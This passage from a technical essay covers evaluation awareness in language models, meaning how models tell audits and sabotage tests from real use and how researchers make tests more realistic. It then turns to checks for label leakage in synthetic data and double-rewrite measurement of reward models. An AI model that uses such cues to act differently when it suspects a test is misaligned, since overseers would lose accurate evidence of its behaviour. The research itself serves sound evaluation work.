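A perfectly realistic environment makes the last ratio 1 but leaves the one before it unchanged. If a chance to sabotage research appears in one test in 100 but only one real session in a million, the task alone multiplies the odds that the session is a test by 10,000. Souly and colleagues say that models' awareness of this may be unavoidable, but that it matters less if real use contains the same tasks in the same proportions, since models would then be equally suspicious in real use.

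Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further and ran models inside the actual software. They built on Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model plays the user and the environment for another. They showed the tested model an audit and a real conversation and recorded how often it judged the audit more realistic. A rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. On coding scenarios, using the real software raised this rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Gains for the other three models were smaller and not statistically significant, and models mentioned being tested about as often as before.

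Their other method had a copy of the tested model criticise each of the auditor's actions and choose the most realistic revision. Over a wider set of scenarios, this raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 10% to 26%. But the audits drifted away from what the designers wanted to test, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. This is a general risk of optimising for realism. For example, if landbirds on lakes look unrealistic because they are rare, the easiest way to make a picture of one more realistic is to put the bird back on land.

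Part of the remaining gap comes from the environment. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated ordinary coding tasks, neither method alone brought the rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. That is much worse than the near-chance results of Souly and colleagues, but the two teams used different models, simulators and real sessions, so it's unclear whether newer models are better at spotting simulations.

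### From format to context

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small language models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. In the three models with under 5 billion parameters, 90% to 96% of the explanations relied on format, such as multiple-choice options, or on artificial details, such as a city called "Exampleville". In the two largest models, with roughly 12 billion parameters, the share was 60% to 66%. About a third of the explanations from these two models relied instead on recalling a known benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the request.

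Rewriting the prompts to sound like real requests was also somewhat less effective on larger models, though the pattern was uneven. It changed the answer from "test" to "real use" for 59.5% of prompts with the smaller Phi-3 model and 48% with the larger one, but only 46.5% with the smallest model of all.

The study depends on explanations that may not reflect how the models reached their answers, and none of the models is close to the frontier in size. GPT-5.2 is far more capable, yet its reasoning in the OpenAI study still relied largely on obvious format cues. A larger model probably still uses format but can also use other cues when the format gives nothing away. That would also explain why the models in the UK AISI study used the stakes as a cue once the software looked realistic. Removing surface cues from generated data may therefore work well for small models but leave cues in the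 content that larger models can use.

### What carries over to training data

Most of the language-model results above come from tests. Training requires a better simulator than testing does, because an agent can learn to exploit even a rare fault, as with the fireballs in Doom. A simulator might still contain such a fault even if another model can't tell it from real tools.

Developers could use the same methods to build training environments from real software, saved code and records of past tool responses, and could check them with the same comparisons. Recorded conversations could also supply the opening of a training task. But an unedited record keeps the correlations of real use, including the shortcuts that generated variation was supposed to break. If the designer adds a temptation to some conversations and the right answer in those is always to refuse, the model can learn to treat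 the addition itself as a cue to refuse.

Developers could address task-driven awareness by varying the content of tasks. If every high-stakes task in training is a trap, a model can learn to be careful only when the stakes look high. Training could also include equally serious tasks in which the right action is to go ahead, much as caption models can be trained on hard positives, which are altered captions that are still correct. This idea extrapolates from the caption experiments, and none of these studies tested it.

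### Rare cases and private records

Real material is hardest to find for the rare cases where designers need it most. If 5% of landbird photographs show water, finding 900 more of them means searching about 18,000 landbird photographs, and if only 0.1% do, it means searching 900,000. Similarly for conversations, Williams and colleagues note that a failure occurring once in 10 million is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

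The case for generation is strongest when a web archive holds few good examples of the subject. Geng and colleagues suggest using generators for combinations that the archive lacks, although generators have also seen these combinations least. They also cite medical work in which researchers adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images. Its output trained a better classifier than medical images retrieved from LAION did.

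Designers may also be unable to search an archive because it is private or proprietary. Generated data could then pass on some of what the archive contains without releasing the records. But Dombrowski and Kainz found that generators sometimes copy whole training images, so using generated data doesn't guarantee privacy.

Using real conversations raises similar privacy concerns. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, removed identifying details and published only overall rates. Training on such conversations would add the risk that the model memorises and repeats them. Outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. Predictions of misbehaviour rates based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those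 based on OpenAI's recent private data. This comparison covers only chat, and the researchers say agents using tools would need separate validation.

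## Testing whether an edit separated the target factor from the label

Each of the four remedies has an intended effect that a designer can test. Controlling the mix should leave no link between label, background and source. Putting every class through the generator should make artifacts equally common under every label. Filtering should leave only edits that worked and that don't reveal the label. Better realism should stop networks from telling generated items from real ones. A collection can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a designer who tests only the chosen remedy's effect can miss an important fault.

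### Checking the edits

The most basic check compares an item before and after the edit. It asks whether the target factor changed and whether anything else did, and these questions need separate answers. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewritten answers to find which incidental attributes influence the language models that grade them. In simplified form, it splits the difference in grades between an answer and its rewrite into four parts:

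difference = intended change + accidental change in quality + other unintended changes + noise.

If a rewrite is meant to make an answer longer but no better, the second part is the effect of any facts the rewriter added, and the third might be the effect of tidier formatting. According to *VoirDire*, checks need only keep these errors small relative to the intended change. That is reasonable for measurement, but training data may need a stricter standard, because even a tiny off-target change that accompanies every edit under one label predicts that label perfectly.

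The checker should also be independent of the generator. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had two language models score rewrites of 50 answer pairs on a scale of 1 to 10 to avoid relying on a single judge, but one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the rewrites. A low score could also mean either that the edit had failed or that it had changed too much, because a single score covered both.

Filtering uses this check directly, but the other remedies need it too, because a failed edit makes the designer's records wrong. Suppose 180 of the 900 pictures recorded as landbirds on water in the uniformly balanced bird collection actually show land. Water then appears behind 950 waterbirds and only 770 landbirds, so the background predicts the bird again. The check misses off-target changes that the checker can't see, such as a faint grid in the pixels.

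### Conditional mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a share p of the pictures in a group are waterbirds, the uncertainty about the bird, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty about the bird is 1 when the two birds are equally common and 0 when only one occurs. The mutual information between label and background, I(Y; B), is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that remains once the background is known. The conditional mutual information, I(Y; B | G), is the average of the mutual information within real pictures and within generated pictures, weighted by each source's share of the collection.

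The uniformly balanced collection has 2,000 real pictures, in which the background matches the bird 95% of the time, and 1,800 generated pictures, in which it never matches. Overall, the two kinds of bird are equally common on each background, so I(Y; B) = 0.

Among the real pictures, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.95) = 0.286 bits, so the background supplies 0.714 bits. Among the generated pictures, the background identifies the bird every time and supplies 1 bit. The average is

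I(Y; B | G) = (2,000/3,800) × 0.714 + (1,800/3,800) × 1 ≈ 0.85 bits.

The same calculation for the other collections gives these figures:

| Collection | Bits from background alone | Bits from background once source is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real pictures only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Uniform balancing | 0 | 0.85 |
| Additive balancing | 0.17 | 0.38 |

A network that can recognise the source can therefore infer more about the bird from the uniformly balanced collection than from the biased photographs. Additive balancing leaves a weaker link. Reweighting by background and source would bring both figures to zero, if no combination is empty.

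This test suits designers who control the mix. It needs only counts, so they can run it before generating any pictures. But it covers only recorded nuisance factors, and it uses the designer's record of the source, which is never given to a network.

### Source classifiers

A source classifier, trained to distinguish real items from generated ones, estimates how much of that record a network could recover from the pictures. A fair test compares real and generated pictures with the same kind of bird and background, such as landbirds on water. In the uniformly balanced collection, a classifier could be right on 3,700 of the 3,800 pictures without detecting any artifacts, by labeling a picture "real" when the bird matches its background and "generated" when it doesn't.

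The result can then replace the designer's record in the information calculation. Suppose the classifier's errors are equally common in every group. If it is right 90% of the time, the background and the classifier's prediction together provide 0.47 bits of information about the bird. At 70% accuracy they provide 0.11 bits, and at 50%, which is chance, they provide none. A moderately better generator could therefore make this combination much less informative about the bird, even if its pictures remained detectable.

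The realism view relies on this test most, but a poor score proves little because a larger or better-trained network might detect what this one missed. The fair comparison also has only 50 real landbirds on water. A high score shows that a network could use the source, but a bird classifier may not do so. If every training item has been through the same generator, the test score matters less than whether the artifacts differ between labels.

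### Hiding part of the input

Partial-input tests, the leak checks described under filtering, can find such differences. Researchers developed them most fully for natural language inference, where the label describes how a second sentence (the hypothesis) relates to a first (the premise). A hypothesis-only classifier is not given the premise, so if the hypotheses alone contain no information about the label, it should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

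For SNLI, a large dataset from Stanford, workers read each photograph's caption and wrote three hypotheses, one true, one possible and one false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) classified 67% of these hypotheses correctly without the premises, against 34% for always choosing the most common label. The workers had repeated a few tricks. Many false hypotheses said that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity.

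Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the same instructions to three language models and produced 133,629 training pairs with each. They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, on the hypotheses from one source at a time. These are its accuracies on each source's evaluation set:

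| Trained on hypotheses from | People | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on human writing did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones. GPT-4 apparently used many of the same strategies as the workers, but more consistently. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in over 10,000 of its contradictions. Incorrect labels don't explain this, since the researchers agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels and 93% of the human ones.

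Using one generator for every class may not be enough to prevent shortcuts. GPT-4 wrote the hypotheses for all three labels from the same instructions, so knowing the source of a hypothesis doesn't help predict its label, yet the label can nearly always be predicted from the hypothesis alone.

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, a longer version of the work, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) found that a simple classifier using just ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses. On the human-written hypotheses, a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues explain that deleting examples with words that reveal the label can backfire. If a designer removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the label is not contradiction. They recommend balancing such words across the labels.

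More recent collections have the same fault. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested whether six simple measurements of an answer, such as its length and its number of negations, could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. They used the same measure as for the chest X-rays, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3, and 0.821 on MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from a medical collection with false answers written by a model. The measurements also helped predict which human-written answers were correct in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with an AUC of 0.715.

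Namjoo and colleagues then removed the TruthfulQA pairs that contributed most to the leak. This left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528. To see whether the removal changed what models learn, they had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the surface features of a true one. A classifier built on the language model Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.5% on these pairs after training on the full collection and 58.0% after training on the reduced one. With Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. A score below 50% suggests that the misleading surface features still had some influence. They acknowledge that a low AUC on six features doesn't guarantee that a collection is free of leaks.

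### What a partial-input score can't tell

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed a leak that no partial-input test can find. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The word A in the premise means entailment if the hypothesis contains B, contradiction if it contains F and neutral if it contains D. Other code words combine in the same way, so the two sentences together always reveal the label, although neither does alone. The uniformly balanced birds have the same structure, since neither background nor source alone predicts the bird.

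They found a weaker version in SNLI itself. Giving a hypothesis-only classifier the last noun of the premise raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, cutting its errors by about 15%. A person could rarely judge the relationship from one noun, so the classifier was probably using a pattern in how people wrote the pairs.

A high partial-input score can also mislead, because a model given the whole input may not use the leak. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model could solve, kept the revealing sentence and rewrote the other so that the correct label changed. A model that relied on the leak would keep giving the old answer. The model given both sentences was right on about three quarters of the 600 edited examples, but on only 42% of those that changed a neutral pair to entailment.

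*When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) reports a similar difference between how much the label leaks into the text and how much the classifier uses the leak. A label's name appeared in 79% to 91% of generated patent documents and 50% of real ones. But the labels whose names were most overrepresented in the generated text were not the ones on which the classifier improved most. This makes the names an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, though the classifier may still have used them.

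Designers who filter or who use one generator for every class depend most on partial-input tests. The image version of the test covers up the bird. If the bird and background are still linked, the bird can be predicted from the background, so the designer should run the test separately for each kind of background.

### Editing there and back

A reversal test examines a trained model by changing one property of an item and recording how the model's output changes. The difficulty is that the edit also adds artifacts, and the model may respond to those. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, reduce this problem by editing twice. They study reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, and measure how much a score depends on an attribute such as length or sentiment. The procedure has five steps:

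1. Take a response and note whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it reverse the attribute again, starting from the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it. The original's score plays no part.
5. Average the differences over many responses.

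Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be rewrites of y with and without the attribute. For a response that starts with the attribute, the difference is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

For one that starts without it, the difference is

δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Suppose a reward model adds one point for politeness and subtracts two for typing errors, and the rewriter corrects typing errors regardless of its instructions.

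| Version | Polite | Typing errors | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Rewritten to be rude | No | No | 6 |
| Rewritten to be polite again | Yes | No | 7 |

Comparing the original with the rude version gives 5 − 6 = −1, as if the reward model gave rudeness a higher score. Comparing the two rewrites instead gives 7 − 6 = 1, the true effect of politeness.

The table also measures the artifacts' effect. The original and the final version are equally polite, so the difference between their values, 7 − 5 = 2, comes entirely from off-target changes. Reber and colleagues use such a difference as evidence that rewrites are imperfect. A designer could also use it to measure how strongly a model responds to a generator's artifacts.

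### When the changes cancel

One of the method's two assumptions is that the rewriter's off-target changes follow the same distribution in both directions. A rewriter that adds explanations when it makes a text polite and removes them when it makes a text rude would violate this assumption. A rewriter whose changes accumulate would also violate it. If every rewrite shortens the text by 10%, the text is 19% shorter after two rewrites, and the effects on the score may not cancel. Starting with equal numbers of texts with and without the attribute helps, because this error has opposite signs in the two groups.

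The other assumption is that the reward is a sum of two separate parts:

R = R₁(x, w, z) + R₂(x, ξ).

Here w is the attribute, z is everything rewriting leaves unchanged, and ξ is everything it might change by accident. The average of R₂ is then the same for both rewrites, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the reward model penalised typing errors more heavily in polite texts, the score could not be written as this sum. Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is correct on average when both assumptions hold, but they don't claim that real rewriters and reward models satisfy those assumptions exactly.

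In one experiment, researchers added typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A reward model should penalize the errors and ignore the first letter. GPT-4o corrected the errors when rewriting the reviews, even though its instructions concerned only the first letter. One review scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after both the first and second rewrites. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, therefore put the effect of starting with a vowel at −2 points. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, put it at zero. As the researchers added more errors across the collection, the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative and the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

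They also measured how length affected a sentiment classifier while making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the correlation grew. For widely used reward models, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than double rewriting did. Some reported length bias may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers, though nobody knows the true effect in those models.

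The method fails when the attribute doesn't apply to the text. One response in a conversation dataset was a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold clothes to the same size or into perfect squares. Rewriting it to positive sentiment and back to negative produced a question about folding them so that they were "annoyingly the same size". The original had no clear sentiment to restore, so the comparison would measure the effect of strange wording. Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and used only collections where the attribute made sense throughout.

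A less obvious failure occurs when the rewriter leaves the attribute unchanged. Both rewrites then score about the same, so the model appears unaffected by the attribute. A difference near zero is little evidence of this unless someone has checked that the edits changed the attribute.

### From measuring to training

Pairs of rewrites might also make good training data, because both members have been through the generator. This is an inference from the method, since the paper only measures reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on rewritten answers. It has a language model change one quality of an answer, for example by making it worse, and change as little else as possible. It describes such rewrites as only approximations of the ideal pair, and its method doesn't include the second rewrite.

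If a model is trained on double rewrites, the number of rewrites could predict the label. For example, if most texts started out polite, most polite versions in the pairs would have been rewritten twice and most rude ones once. Starting with equal numbers of polite and rude texts would prevent this, but it would not help if the rewriter left different marks when making texts polite than when making them rude.

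Double rewriting could also work for images, though the experiments covered only text. A designer could edit a photo of a landbird to replace the land background with water, edit the result to restore a land background, and then compare a classifier's outputs on the two edited images. Both images would contain the generator's artifacts, so this test would suit designers who pass every class through the generator.

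### Testing the trained model

The designer has to test the trained model to find out whether artifacts caused harm. One way is to measure accuracy for each combination of label and source. Babu and colleagues used this method to expose the source shortcut in heart scans.

In the bird example, these accuracies can look excellent while the model fails. Suppose a network has learned the two-part rule that combines background and source. The real test pictures have the usual mix of backgrounds, and the generated ones come from the same scheme as the training set. The network then scores 95% on real pictures of each bird and 100% on generated pictures of each. To see the failure, the designer must divide the results by background as well and include all eight combinations:

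| Bird and background | Accuracy on real pictures | Accuracy on generated pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird on water | 100% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 0% | 100% |
| Landbird on land | 100% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 0% | 100% |

This network would get a perfect score on a test set made only of generated landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The designer would conclude that it had learned to handle unusual backgrounds, although it fails on every real example of them. A balanced generated set would expose this rule, but it would not expose a network that recognises birds by features found only in generated pictures, or one that uses the background only in real pictures.

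Testing on generated data can also lead a designer to choose the wrong method. In the animal experiments by Qraitem and colleagues, additive balancing beat uniform balancing by 12 points on the worst group of generated pictures but lost to it by almost 11 on the worst group of real ones. Additive balancing was also slightly ahead on the average over real groups, so the problem wasn't visible in that average either.

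Worst-group accuracy on real data is the fairest way to compare the four remedies, because it doesn't depend on how the training data was made. It can still miss a nuisance factor that nobody recorded, and it doesn't show why a model failed. It also requires real examples of the rare combinations, which the designer lacked in the first place. With 50 test pictures and a true accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 pictures. The corresponding test for an agent is to run it in the real software on the kinds of task the generated environments were meant to teach.

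### An order for the tests

The sequence below puts cheap tests before expensive ones, except that the designer sets aside the real test data at the start.

1. **Reserve real exceptions.** Before generating anything, keep some real examples of every rare combination out of training and out of any material used to adjust the generator.
2. **Check the edits.** Have people inspect a random sample, recording separately whether the target factor changed and whether anything else did. If many edits failed, the later counts will be wrong.
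3. **Count the combinations.** Calculate the information that each known nuisance factor provides about the label, both alone and together with the source. Change the mix or the weights if either figure is well above zero.
4. **Hide the defining feature.** Train a model on what remains, and repeat the test with a different type of model if the result is close to guessing. If the model can predict the label, find the cue and balance it across the labels.
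5. **Train a source classifier.** This is worth doing mainly if step 3 left a link that the designer can't remove. A high score is then a reason to train in separate stages or to pass the real items through the generator too.
6. **Test on the reserved examples.** Report accuracy for every group, and compare it with a model trained only on real data with the rare groups weighted more heavily. If the generated data doesn't improve on that, the designer has no reason to use it.
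7. **Edit there and back.** If the worst group still does badly, use double edits to find out whether the model responds to the nuisance factor, to the generator's marks or to both.
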